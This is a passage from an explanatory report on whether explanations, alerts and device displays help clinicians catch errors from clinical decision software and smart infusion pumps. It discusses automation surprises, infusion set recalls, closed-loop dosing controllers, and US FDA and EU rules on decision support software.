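| Festor and colleagues | Yes | No | Whether doctors reject dangerous advice |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | Whether doctors read the reason |
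| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether a reason reveals the error and the reader acts |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether a reason reveals the error and the reader acts |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | No | Whether readers who find fault with the evidence reject the answer |

None of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they described how the model actually reached its advice. In the Imperial simulation and the antidepressant study, the researchers wrote both the advice and the explanations, so there was no working model to describe. The radiologists read real output from GPT-4, but nobody checked whether the stated steps had produced the diagnosis, and earlier research on such explanations gives little reason to assume that they had.

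Clinicians seem to have the most trouble recognising that the advice is wrong. The dermatology results suggest that physicians usually act once they find fault with the evidence, since they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases. The eye-tracking results suggest that doctors look at explanations at least some of the time. But clinicians often miss the error when the explanation sounds medically sensible, as most explanations of wrong advice do.

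### Replies from advocates of explanation

Advocates of explanations can fairly say that researchers have mostly tested crude ones. The 2023 Imperial study listed five measurements without connecting them to the dose, and the simulation used the same text for safe and unsafe advice. In the antidepressant study, the explanations highlighted parts of the patient's history but gave no reason why these favoured a drug. These studies therefore don't show that a well-designed explanation cannot work.

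The experiments also leave out the situation where an explanation should help most, when the clinician has information that the software lacks. Clinicians reading a written case have only the information on the page. The Imperial simulation added a mannequin, a chart and a nurse, but its unsafe advice was an extreme dose rather than a sensible response to a false reading. None of these studies gave participants separate information that cast doubt on one of the software's inputs and then tested whether an explanation led them to use that information.

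This reply is convincing, but it narrows the claim to explanations that show the readings behind a recommendation, and when each was taken, so that staff can spot a false reading. It does not justify relying on a bar chart or a paragraph of reasoning to protect patients from a model that has learned the wrong thing.

Another reply is that the samples were too small. This is a good objection to the eye-tracking study, which had 19 physicians, and to many others in the field. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies in their review had 16 or fewer participants. But the objection is less persuasive against the antidepressant study, which had enough clinicians to detect a fairly small effect in its main comparisons. The radiology experiment collected 2,020 diagnoses and did detect a benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Its evidence on wrong advice is weaker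 because it comes from a handful of cases, so larger studies need more cases with wrong advice as well as more clinicians.

Advocates also point out that most participants were new to the software and used it for an hour or less, whereas a doctor on a real unit could learn over months which explanations tend to accompany bad advice. The trial in Pakistan shows that a 20-hour general course does not prevent harm from wrong answers, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced that harm. Practice with one system's actual mistakes, including feedback on the ones the clinician missed, might work better.

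General familiarity with the technology may not be enough to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to score lower, yet they were more confident in their choices and rated the recommendations more highly. Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, so clinicians who rejected nearly all of them also rejected a lot of good advice.

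## Do clinicians understand what the device is doing?

All four positions assume that clinicians know what the device is doing at the moment, which a general understanding of machine learning does not tell them. A reason, a reliability figure, a rare warning or a list of options helps a nurse only if the nurse also knows what the device has checked, what state it is in and what it will do next. Experienced clinicians can be wrong about all three, sometimes because of what the device displays.

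### A drug that flowed from a device marked "off"

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a heart bypass operation in which the anaesthesia team had set up five infusion controllers, devices that regulated a drip by counting the drops falling through a small chamber. When the patient's systolic blood pressure rose above 160, a physician started sodium nitroprusside to lower it.

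1. A closed valve blocked the line. The device counted no drops and sounded an alarm.
2. The physician opened the valve and restarted the device. The team had unknowingly assembled it in a way that let the drug run freely, so the drug now poured through in a continuous stream. A stream has no separate drops, so the device gave the same alarm again.
3. The blood pressure was already falling. The physician concluded that the patient no longer needed the drug and pressed "off". The device powered down, but the drug kept flowing.
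4. The systolic pressure fell below 60. The team searched for a cause, saw that the controller was off, and ruled it out.

The physicians gave the right drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, and the patient was not harmed. They noticed the nitroprusside bag only when they went to hang another drug beside it, and by then the nitroprusside bag was nearly empty.

Both alarms went off because the device had counted no drops. A message saying so would have been accurate both times. But the first time the patient was getting no drug, and the second time far too much. To tell the two apart, the physicians needed to know how the device measured flow and when that measurement failed.

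These physicians had used the device quite often. But its sensor covered the drip chamber, an aluminium shield hid the bag, and the tubes from several devices were hard to trace. The incident during this operation was one of a series in which the same type of device delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off or halted.

### Mental models, modes and surprises

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a device behaves. The physicians' model included the reasonable but wrong assumption that a device delivers nothing when it is off. A mode is a state of the device that changes what a button does or a number means. A mode error is an action that is wrong in the current mode but would be right in another.

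Something similar happens when a nurse types a number into the wrong field on a pump, as in the propofol case described earlier. Patient Safety Solutions cites ECRI's judgement that these errors are relatively frequent and that many go unreported. In the invented noradrenaline case, if a nurse types the flow rate, 5.25, into the dose field, the hard limit blocks the entry. But if the nurse types the dose, 0.1, into the flow field, the pump is set to 0.1 mL/h, about a fiftieth of what the patient needs. Only a lower limit could trigger an alert for that entry, and low-dose warnings are among those that hospitals are tempted to remove.

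The fullest research on such misunderstandings comes from aircraft cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises years of simulator studies, surveys and incident reports about pilots and automated flight systems. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. By then, the crew's understanding has usually differed from the system's actual settings for some time. Crews seldom notice this from the displays and instead discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, which may leave little time to recover.

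The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user's mental model has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Woods and Sarter report the same patterns in critical care, citing Cook and Woods on physicians' use of computers and Obradovich and Woods on a computer-based infusion device. In the second study, nurses had to adapt a pump for terbutaline, a drug that doctors used to delay premature labour. For an intensive care nurse, the equivalent of the missed altitude is an unexplained change in blood pressure, which appears after the patient has already received the wrong dose.

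In the heart surgery studies, physicians also most needed to understand the device when they were busiest, as the patient was coming off the bypass machine. The most alarms and the hardest troubleshooting came then. The device could display different messages for the same fault, depending on an operating mode that it did not show. Users did not know that it overshot at slow rates or that it controlled the flow erratically while they were moving a patient.

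*Behind Human Error* argues that poor displays can also make people overconfident in their mental models. If so, asking nurses whether they understand a pump is an unreliable test of whether they do.

### Programming errors that produce no alert

Dose limits exist because older pumps would accept almost any entry. APSF (2003), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, noted that a hospital might use the same pump for a 200 kg adult and then a 600 g newborn, so it had to accept a very wide range of rates. In one fatal error, someone entered 90 mg of morphine an hour instead of 9.0. Limits are good at catching entries like that, but the errors that remain are often ones they cannot detect.

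In 2017, a pharmacist in the 23-bed intensive care unit of an Irish children's hospital looked for such errors by comparing 1,023 infusions at the bedside with the electronic orders and the data the pumps had sent to the record. Nurses used the drug library for 99% of the infusions it covered. The pharmacist found at least one medication error in 13% of infusions, or 5.4% after excluding unrecorded extra doses that nurses gave from a running infusion. Only 16 errors involved programming the pump, and none of the errors found caused lasting harm. The count excluded late and missed doses and most errors in preparing the drug, so the true rate was probably higher.

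Twelve of the 16 programming errors involved the wrong library entry or the wrong fluid. The table lists cases from that unit alongside two common errors and shows whether the pump's limits could have produced an alert for each.

| Error | What happened | Could a dose limit have caught it? | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong library entry | Paracetamol ran under the entry for a plain fluid, over 70 minutes instead of 15 | No; the rate was normal for the fluid | The drug's name on the pump compared with the label |
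| Wrong weight | The pump still had 3.0 kg after the record changed to 3.41 kg | No; both weights were plausible | A comparison with the record |
| Wrong concentration | The pump was set for heparin twice as strong as the heparin in the syringe, so the patient briefly got half the dose | No; both strengths were in use | A barcode on the syringe |
| Wrong time unit | Vancomycin was set to run over 60 hours instead of 60 minutes | No; the drug was not in the library | The finishing time, shown prominently |
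| Wrong extra dose | A patient received two doses of morphine, each four times the intended amount | Yes, with a tight enough limit | "4 times the order" |
| Secondary infusion hung too low | The second bag runs unpredictably or not at all | No; the programmed dose is correct | A look at the drip chambers |
| Library bypassed | The nurse programs only a rate and a volume | No; the limits do not apply | A clear sign that dose checking is off |

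An explanation with the alert would have helped in at most one of these cases, because the others would not have triggered an alert. In several, clinicians needed different information, such as the finishing time, which the pump can calculate from data it already has.

A secondary infusion is a second bag, often of an antibiotic, that runs through the same pump and tubing as the main fluid. It has to hang higher than the main bag so that its greater pressure makes it flow instead of the main fluid. *Safe Use of Smart Pumps*, from Hospital Prescriber's Letter, warns about bag height and about mix-ups between lines or pump channels. The pump may deliver exactly the volume the nurse set, but from the wrong bag. A nurse who knows that the pump does not identify the fluid in the tube has a reason to check the bags.

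Library use also varies far more than the Irish figure suggests. Observers visited 16 UK hospitals, 11 of which had smart pumps, and found that nurses were giving only 17.7% of the observed infusions through a drug library. A nurse moving between hospitals, or between two pumps at one bed, could easily assume that a check is running when it is not.

In the Irish unit, some errors also entered the patient's record. Three infusions of albumin contained the diuretic furosemide but ran under the library entry for albumin alone. More than a third of the morphine infusions had at least one extra dose that appeared in the record only as part of the hourly volume total. A doctor trying to work out why a child's blood pressure had dropped would have found no entry for the extra sedation at the time it was given. Software that learns or predicts from such records has the same gap, so it can't list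 a dose it has no entry for among its reasons.

### What silence means

Suppose a nurse enters 0.4 instead of 0.1 and the pump gives no alert. The lack of an alert means only that 0.4 is within the limits for adult intensive care, but the nurse may take it as approval, and so may a colleague who double-checks the entry.

The pump gives no alert when the dose is correct, when it is wrong but within the limits, when the nurse has chosen the wrong drug, or when the nurse has bypassed the drug library. If the hospital has removed alerts, the pump may also give none because a warning that staff remember no longer exists. Reducing alerts is therefore justified only if staff also know which checks the hospital has switched off.

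One remedy is a short status line that does not interrupt anyone:

> Dose is within unit limits (up to 0.5). Not compared with the order. Concentration entered by hand.

This line would show the nurse what still needs to be checked. But people stop noticing text that is always there, so a designer could show the line only while the nurse is confirming a dose, or only when a check that normally runs is unavailable.

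Linking the pump to the electronic order would let the software catch the 0.4, but the link can fail too. In March 2025, according to HealthExec's *FDA issues two serious patient safety alerts*, BD warned that a backlog in the software connecting its Alaris pumps to hospital systems could send outdated programming requests. Suppose a doctor had ordered 0.4 overnight and reduced it to 0.1 in the morning. An outdated request could load 0.4, which is a real order for the right patient and is within the limits. Checking the pump against the order would miss the error if the check used the same delayed data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the problem in its most serious class, though nobody had reported an injury. The new instructions told clinicians to review every infusion setting before use. A nurse who believes automatic programming makes that review unnecessary is the most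 likely to miss the error.

Dose limits also apply only to the number entered, not to the fluid delivered. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event with Smart Intravenous Infusion Pump* describes a pump with both soft and hard limits that still let fluid run freely because the tubing was loaded wrongly. *Hypertensive Crisis During Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange*, by Snijder, Knape and colleagues, describes a patient whose blood pressure rose sharply during a routine task, as staff replaced a noradrenaline syringe.

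### A pump that mismeasures its own delivery

A recall of BD Alaris infusion sets raises a harder problem, because a nurse could program the pump perfectly and understand every message and still be misled. An infusion set is the tubing that carries fluid from the bag through the pump to the patient. Filters, valves and side ports in some sets changed how the pump performed. The FDA's *Update on Alert* of 2025 compared BD's new measurements with the ranges in the user manual:

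| Measure | User manual | Sets with a filter in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Error in flow, below 1 mL/h | −8% to +5.5% | −12.5% to +5% |
| Error in a first dose of less than 1 mL | 0% to +49.8% | −15.1% to +102.4% |
| Longest delay before an alarm for a blockage between pump and patient, below 1 mL/h | 59 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Longest delay before an alarm for a blockage between bag and pump, below 1 mL/h | 2 hours 22 minutes | 3 hours 44 minutes |
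| Fluid released when a blockage clears | Up to 0.3 mL | Up to 0.9 mL |

*FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026), a 5 October news report based on the agency's notice, states that further testing showed BD had still overestimated the sets' performance, which was significantly worse in some cases. The new data replace the 2025 figures. Most of the deviations occur at rates under 1 mL/h and with single doses of 5 mL or less. The FDA warned that users may not identify the pump as the cause of an important change in a patient's condition.

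The error in flow looks small beside a tenfold slip, but the delays and the released fluid are more serious. A 4 kg baby on noradrenaline at 0.1 mcg/kg/min, from the same 80 mcg/mL solution as in the invented case, would need 0.3 mL/h. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, but on the 2025 figures a blocked line could leave the baby without it for almost two hours before the pump sounded an alarm. For the 70 kg patient, the 0.9 mL released when a blockage clears would deliver 72 mcg at once, which is about ten minutes' supply.

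The screen could keep showing the prescribed dose throughout the blockage. A doctor who saw noradrenaline running at 0.1 and blood pressure falling would probably conclude that the patient was getting worse, and might double the rate. When the line cleared, the patient would get the trapped drug and then the doubled dose. A dosing model that used the recorded rate of 0.1 would make the same mistake, and its explanation would cite a dose the patient had not received. No message can justify an output based on a false measurement. A hospital's figures on how often alerts are correct would not reveal the fault either, since the pump would have produced no alert.

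*FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (2026), a news report about a supplier whose kits contain the affected sets, lists blood-pressure drugs among the low-rate infusions that put critically ill patients at risk. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths as of 19 August 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because staff will not report the pump unless they suspect it.

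In 2025, the FDA advised hospitals to use other infusion sets or a syringe pump, giving priority to critical care and young children. If neither was available, staff could use the affected sets with closer monitoring. Before clearing a blockage, they should shut off the flow to the patient. A nurse needs to know this before the pressure starts to fall, because it concerns the device and not any single alert.

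### Pumps that adjust the dose themselves

Closed-loop systems adjust an infusion in response to a measurement from the patient, such as blood glucose for insulin or blood pressure for vasopressors. They are designed to act without a fresh instruction each time, which meets the first of Woods and Sarter's three conditions. Whether they surprise people then depends on the other two, users' mental models and feedback.

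In an invented example, a controller holds a patient's mean blood pressure at 65. At eight in the evening it is giving noradrenaline at 0.1 mcg/kg/min. By ten it has raised the dose to 0.45 in small steps, and the pressure is still 65. A nurse who looks only at the pressure sees a stable patient, though the patient now needs more than four times as much drug to stay there. When the dose reaches the permitted maximum of 0.5, the controller stops raising it and the pressure falls. The nurse then has to take over while the pressure is falling, without having followed the patient's decline. Woods and Sarter list a late or bumpy transfer of control among the factors that turn a minor problem into an accident. One pilot's complaint that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in" also fits the gradual rise in dose.

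The screen should therefore show the trend in the dose as prominently as the pressure, and warn well before the limit:

> AUTOMATIC. Mean pressure 65 (target 65), from arterial line. Noradrenaline 0.45, up from 0.10 since 20:00. Maximum 0.50. If you switch to manual, the dose stays at 0.45 until you change it.

The last sentence addresses the mistake in the nitroprusside case. "Off" could mean that the controller stops adjusting the dose, that the pump stops, or that the pump returns to an earlier rate. With noradrenaline, stopping the pump could be fatal within minutes. The button's label should state the result, for example "Keep 0.45 and control by hand".

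Showing the source of the measurement matters more when a controller changes the dose itself than when a system only gives advice. After a false low reading from the arterial line, like the one at 14:05, a nurse can reject a recommendation to raise noradrenaline, but a controller may already have raised the dose. Staff need a way to pause the controller while they use the line, and a visible reminder that it is paused, because a nurse may forget to resume automatic control, which is a mode error. An insulin controller has a similar problem when staff stop a patient's tube feed for a scan, because glucose may not fall until some time after the feed stops.

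*Behind Human Error* reports that when one hospital introduced a monitoring system that combined data from many devices in windows and menus, physicians avoided most of its options. They kept the screen in one layout and adjusted it only in quiet periods. An infusion controller's mode, dose trend and limits should therefore always be visible, without opening a menu. Pilots coped with complex automation in busy periods by switching to more direct control, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important lesson was when to turn the automation off. A nurse can safely switch to manual control only with recent practice at controlling the drug by hand.

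### Understanding the system and understanding one recommendation

With advisory software, clinicians can misunderstand the system's purpose even when each recommendation is clear. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2024), Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed about five doctors and three nurses from intensive care units in three London hospitals about introducing the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of vasopressor and fluid. Some described how their units treat sepsis. Others worked through the case of a 45-year-old woman and decided on her treatment at four, seven and ten hours, both before and after seeing the software's doses. The software suggested less vasopressor and more fluid than she had actually received. At seven hours, it suggested about a third of the vasopressor dose and nearly twice the fluid.

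A junior nurse objected to the AI Clinician's recommendation of extra fluid because the patient was producing little urine. This nurse disagreed about the particular patient, and would have been helped by the evidence behind the recommendation. A senior charge nurse could not see why the software recommended continuing a small dose of vasopressor after the blood pressure had reached its target. That nurse misunderstood the software's goal, assuming that it adjusts the drug to reach a target pressure, as a nurse would, when it is designed to improve survival.

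A sentence in training such as "This system does not aim for a blood pressure" might have corrected that assumption, but a list of the five inputs that most influenced the dose would not have. Even with that training, the nurse would not have known whether this woman needed the drug. Staff can learn the system's purpose, its time step and what it does not account for once, with on-screen reminders when these matter, but the reasons for a particular recommendation have to be shown with it.

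In the pilot study, a first-year doctor with neither would follow the software on a night shift only if its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. Used that way, the software can make doctors more confident but will rarely give them a new idea. Micocci and colleagues recommend teaching staff how the algorithm works, including how reinforcement learning could improve care. Their interviews better support teaching what this system aims for and leaves out, though they did not test either kind of training. With so few participants and one patient, the study can identify misunderstandings but cannot show how common they are.

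### Training or redesign

The evidence that design causes misunderstandings is stronger than the evidence that any particular training cures them. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe a series of military air crashes that investigators in 1947 blamed on the pilots. The psychologists Fitts and Jones then found that pilots often misread certain instruments or operated the wrong control, and that the cockpit's layout made these mistakes likely. Changing the displays and controls changed how pilots performed. Woods and Cook say researchers can often predict which kinds of error a design will produce, though not when or how many. A hospital choosing a pump could use such predictions, for instance by watching nurses enter a dose on a screen that places the dose and flow fields side by side.

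Training has a weaker record in these studies. Pilots could recall facts about their automation but failed to apply them in flight, and they tended to stay proficient only in the few modes they used regularly. The heart surgery physicians knew that their infusion devices were easy to set up wrongly and took precautions, most of which did not work. Training is still useful, because clinicians cannot learn from a pump's screen that its filter delays the alarm. But these findings suggest that training should include practice with the device in unusual states, such as a paused controller or a blocked line, as well as a description of its features.

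None of these sources measured clinicians' understanding before and after a change to a modern smart pump's display. Such a study would have to test understanding separately from performance, because the nurses in the pump simulation described earlier would have passed a test that counted only finished tasks. The gaps in their knowledge might have stayed hidden until an infusion went wrong.

Hindsight also makes it harder for hospitals to find these gaps through incident reviews. Woods and Cook describe research in which anaesthetists judged identical care more harshly when they knew that the patient had done badly. Reviewers who know that the bag was empty find it obvious that the team should have looked at it, so they may recommend more vigilance instead of changes to the display. Regulators sometimes treat users' errors as problems with the pump. An FDA alert about an earlier Alaris recall,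 republished by TechNation, lists errors in programming custom concentrations alongside software faults and failed battery alarms.

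## Is there time to review a reason, and what does the law require?

A nurse who understands the pump still needs time to use what it displays, and the time available depends on what is happening to the patient. When the soft-limit alert appears for the invented tenfold error, the pump has not yet started the new dose, so the nurse can stop and read without causing an overdose. But if the nurse is replacing an empty syringe, the patient is getting no noradrenaline, and the last of it wears off within minutes. If the nurse has already pressed "yes", the patient receives 63 mcg more than intended every minute.

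### Seconds for an alert, minutes for a plan

Some reasons take only a few seconds to read. The reworded noradrenaline warning suggested earlier, with its note that 1.0 is ten times the order, has 23 words. At four words a second, a nurse reads it in about six seconds and needs a few more to look at the prescription. A chart of 48 inputs or a description of the model's training data would take far longer.

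A real correction can be almost as quick. In the fentanyl case from Utah, the small excess the patient received implies that staff corrected the pump within about 45 seconds, including the software's built-in 30-second delay.

Doctors choosing a treatment have a little more time. In the Imperial College prescribing experiment, they averaged about 80 seconds per patient, whether or not they saw an explanation. These doctors were working at a computer, with no patient getting worse in front of them.

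The international standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarms as high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A blocked noradrenaline line would rank high because the harm could be both serious and fast. Designers could use the same two criteria to decide how much of a reason to show. They could show a few words when harm is minutes away, and more when a doctor is planning the next four hours.

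### A triage experiment in Vienna

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, tested explanations under a time limit. They asked 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians, 21 of them still in training, to imagine that 59 patients on ordinary wards needed assessment during a shortage of intensive care beds. Using real patient records on paper, the physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, gave a second estimate, and then chose between admission and palliative care. They had four hours, or about four minutes per patient.

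The physicians believed that two artificial intelligence systems were advising them, but in fact both gave the same estimate, based on an existing score for patients with COVID-19. Only one added an explanation. For each patient, each physician saw one of the two systems, chosen at random. The explanation was a chart of the factors that had supposedly mattered most, but it mixed real and invented factors and showed randomly generated values.

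Physicians moved a median of 31% of the way towards the advice when it came with an explanation and 35% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30% of cases they did not move at all, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway.

The median change was only four percentage points, but this could matter for a patient near the threshold for admission. Physicians were about equally likely to admit or refuse a patient whose survival chance they put at 50%. A patient they put at 54% had about a 64% chance of admission, judging by how their decisions varied with their estimates.

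In questionnaires at least seven months after the last session, the physicians who could still remember gave the explained system a median of 7 out of 10 for trust and the unexplained one 4, although the explained system's advice had not influenced them more. Some had questioned particular items in the explanation, and Laxar and colleagues think this may have made them more sceptical of the advice. That scepticism was reasonable, because the explanation was partly fictional.

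The researchers also suggest that the physicians had too little time to question the advice. The experiment cannot test this because all the physicians worked under the time limit. It offers only weak evidence about hurry. The median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first to 152 for the last, and physicians did not defer to the advice more as they sped up, but they may have been faster simply because they had practised the task. The study also measured how much the advice influenced the physicians' estimates, not how accurate those estimates were, so it cannot show whether either version of the advice improved them.

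### When US law exempts decision support

US law gives the time available for review a direct role in deciding which software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

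1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
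4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias in urgent situations. The statutory criterion does not mention time. The limit is the FDA's interpretation, and its guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer could argue that its software allows a proper review even in an emergency.

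The agency previously attached the limit to the third criterion. It moved the limit in a revision of 6 January 2026, then reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference. The law firm Covington considers the overall approach unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not made clear which decisions are time-critical (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). An article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

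In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may escape enforcement, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours will not. Likewise, software for planning back pain care may escape enforcement if the pain is chronic, but not if it follows an injury. The agency also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, though a doctor might have days to respond. By that standard, most predictions about intensive care patients would be time-critical too.

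### What the FDA wants software to disclose

For software that does allow time for review, the FDA recommends disclosing:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how staff should obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
- in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method or logic, the data they used and the results of clinical studies
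- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything that is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

This list combines two of the positions on what an alert should tell its reader. Study results let a clinician judge reliability, and the patient's details help explain the particular output. The agency also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's results to the criteria in a guideline.

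Only the facts about the individual patient need to appear in the alert. The rest can go in the labelling, which includes the instructions. The agency warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available. In the invented sepsis alert, the screen should show "No lactate result since 04:00" and leave the list of hospitals that supplied the training data to the labelling.

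One of the agency's examples shows how much disclosure it expects. Software recommends follow-up after a mammogram, and its makers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The number of cases does not let a doctor judge whether the advice suits the patient. The software fails the fourth criterion, even though the decision is not urgent, because the makers do not adequately identify the inputs, describe how the cases were distributed, or show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

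### Does urgency rule out review?

The agency's reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. Clinicians who cannot review the basis of a recommendation will tend to rely on it.
2. Reviewing the basis takes time.
3. An urgent decision does not leave that time.
4. Clinicians therefore cannot be expected to catch the software's errors in urgent decisions, so the FDA should oversee the software.

Whether review takes too long depends on what the clinician has to review. A nurse can check "10 times the order" in seconds, even when the patient's blood pressure is falling. Nobody can assess a reinforcement-learning model's training data at the bedside, and most clinicians could not do it even if they had an afternoon. The agency disqualifies urgent alerts however simple the reason is. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it gives developers of these alerts no regulatory reward for making the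 basis easy to check.

Clinicians may also reject advice without reviewing its basis. In the Imperial simulation, physicians stopped most of the extreme doses, probably by comparing them with the doses they had already chosen. Nurses who override nearly every pump alert are hardly relying on the alerts, and the greater danger with a familiar warning may be that they dismiss it unread. The claim that clinicians will rely on recommendations they cannot review is more convincing when a recommendation looks plausible and comes before they have formed their own view.

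More time does not ensure a useful review either. The Vienna physicians had minutes for each patient, and the explanation made no measurable difference to how closely they followed the advice. This result is a reason to doubt that clinicians will catch errors in the software the agency exempts, though it does not undermine the agency's case for overseeing urgent software.

Much of the review can happen before an emergency. A committee can question the reasons for a noradrenaline limit of 0.5 when it writes the drug library, and a doctor can learn a model's purpose and weaknesses in training. Staff can also review alerts afterwards by comparing the pump's log with the prescriptions, which may protect later patients. However, the legal test is whether the professional can review the basis for a recommendation about an individual patient. A committee that approved the limit in March could not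 have known that an arterial line would give a false reading at 14:05. The nurse needs to know this at the time, so it would be sensible to cover the general basis in training and show only the patient's own data on the screen.

A hospital can still use software that fails the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, explains that the FDA divides decision support into exempt software and software that it regulates as a medical device. The maker of regulated software may have to meet the agency's requirements for devices. In effect, if the clinician has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation, the regulator does part of that work in advance. This resembles the view that clinicians need validated software more than explained software. However, regulation does not guarantee a randomised trial, and the agency chooses not to enforce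 its requirements for some devices.

### Four messages under the US rule

The FDA gives examples of drug-interaction warnings and sepsis alerts, but not of a pump's dose warning or a recommended vasopressor dose. The classifications of the last two in this table are inferences from the criteria.

| Message | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about an interaction between two prescribed drugs | Exempt, if the doctor can review its basis | The FDA lists it as an example |
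| Alert that a patient may have sepsis | Medical device | The FDA lists it as an example: a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision |
| Recommended noradrenaline dose in sepsis | Almost certainly a medical device | A specific treatment for an urgent decision |
| Pump's dose-limit alert | Very probably part of a medical device | It is built into the pump and often concerns an urgent infusion |

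An interaction warning has the strongest case for exemption because its basis can be short and public, such as the drug's approved labelling. The same warning may appear during a calm morning round or while a patient is collapsing, but exemption depends on the software's intended use rather than on how much time a particular doctor has.

The pump alert is the hardest to classify. The agency allows an exemption for software that flags test results outside a range set by staff when a doctor prescribes a drug, such as low potassium when the prescription is for the heart drug digoxin. A soft limit is similar in that a committee chose it and anyone can understand it, but the alert is part of the software that controls the infusion, and a nurse starting noradrenaline often cannot wait. A hard limit is further from the exemption because it blocks the dose instead of only informing the nurse's judgement.

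A system like the AI Clinician would probably fail several of the criteria for exemption. It recommends a single combination of doses for patients who need urgent treatment. It also uses repeated measurements, and the agency treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern even when the software takes them from the patient's record. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid may be exempt.

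The rule therefore gives developers a reason to offer lists of options instead of a single recommendation, since a list can help a product qualify for exemption. The agency believes that a list leaves more room for the clinician's judgement. But in the October 2026 sepsis experiment, physicians who saw options to consider chose no better than those who saw one recommendation, so the list format may not help the doctors who use it.

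### European duties from 2028

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies decision software largely by the harm a wrong decision could cause, with no exemption for software whose reasons a clinician can review. Software that recommends noradrenaline doses could fall in the highest class, because a wrong dose can kill. The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking into account users' training and the conditions in which they work. For a nurse using a pump, those conditions include several alarms sounding at once.

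The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that most medical devices that use AI fall in this group because the device rules already require an independent body to assess them. A pump that only compares a dose with a limit that people set is unlikely to count as an AI system, so this part of the Act would probably not apply to it.

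Two of the duties directly concern explanations. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or exempts urgent decisions.

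These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis model in 2027 and use it for years without the AI Act's transparency duties applying to it.

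One reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards that would give manufacturers a recognised way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. That standard covers quality management, so manufacturers still have no agreed European test of whether a display is transparent enough.

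The duties could change again before they take effect. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit duties under the AI Act where the device rules already give equivalent protection. During negotiations on the Omnibus, manufacturers wanted a single set of requirements under the device rules, and MedTech Europe, their trade association, says the Parliament supported them. The national governments insisted on keeping both laws and prevailed.

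The Commission has separately proposed a reform that would put the device rules first, but it is not yet law. The Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026 and kept most of it, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

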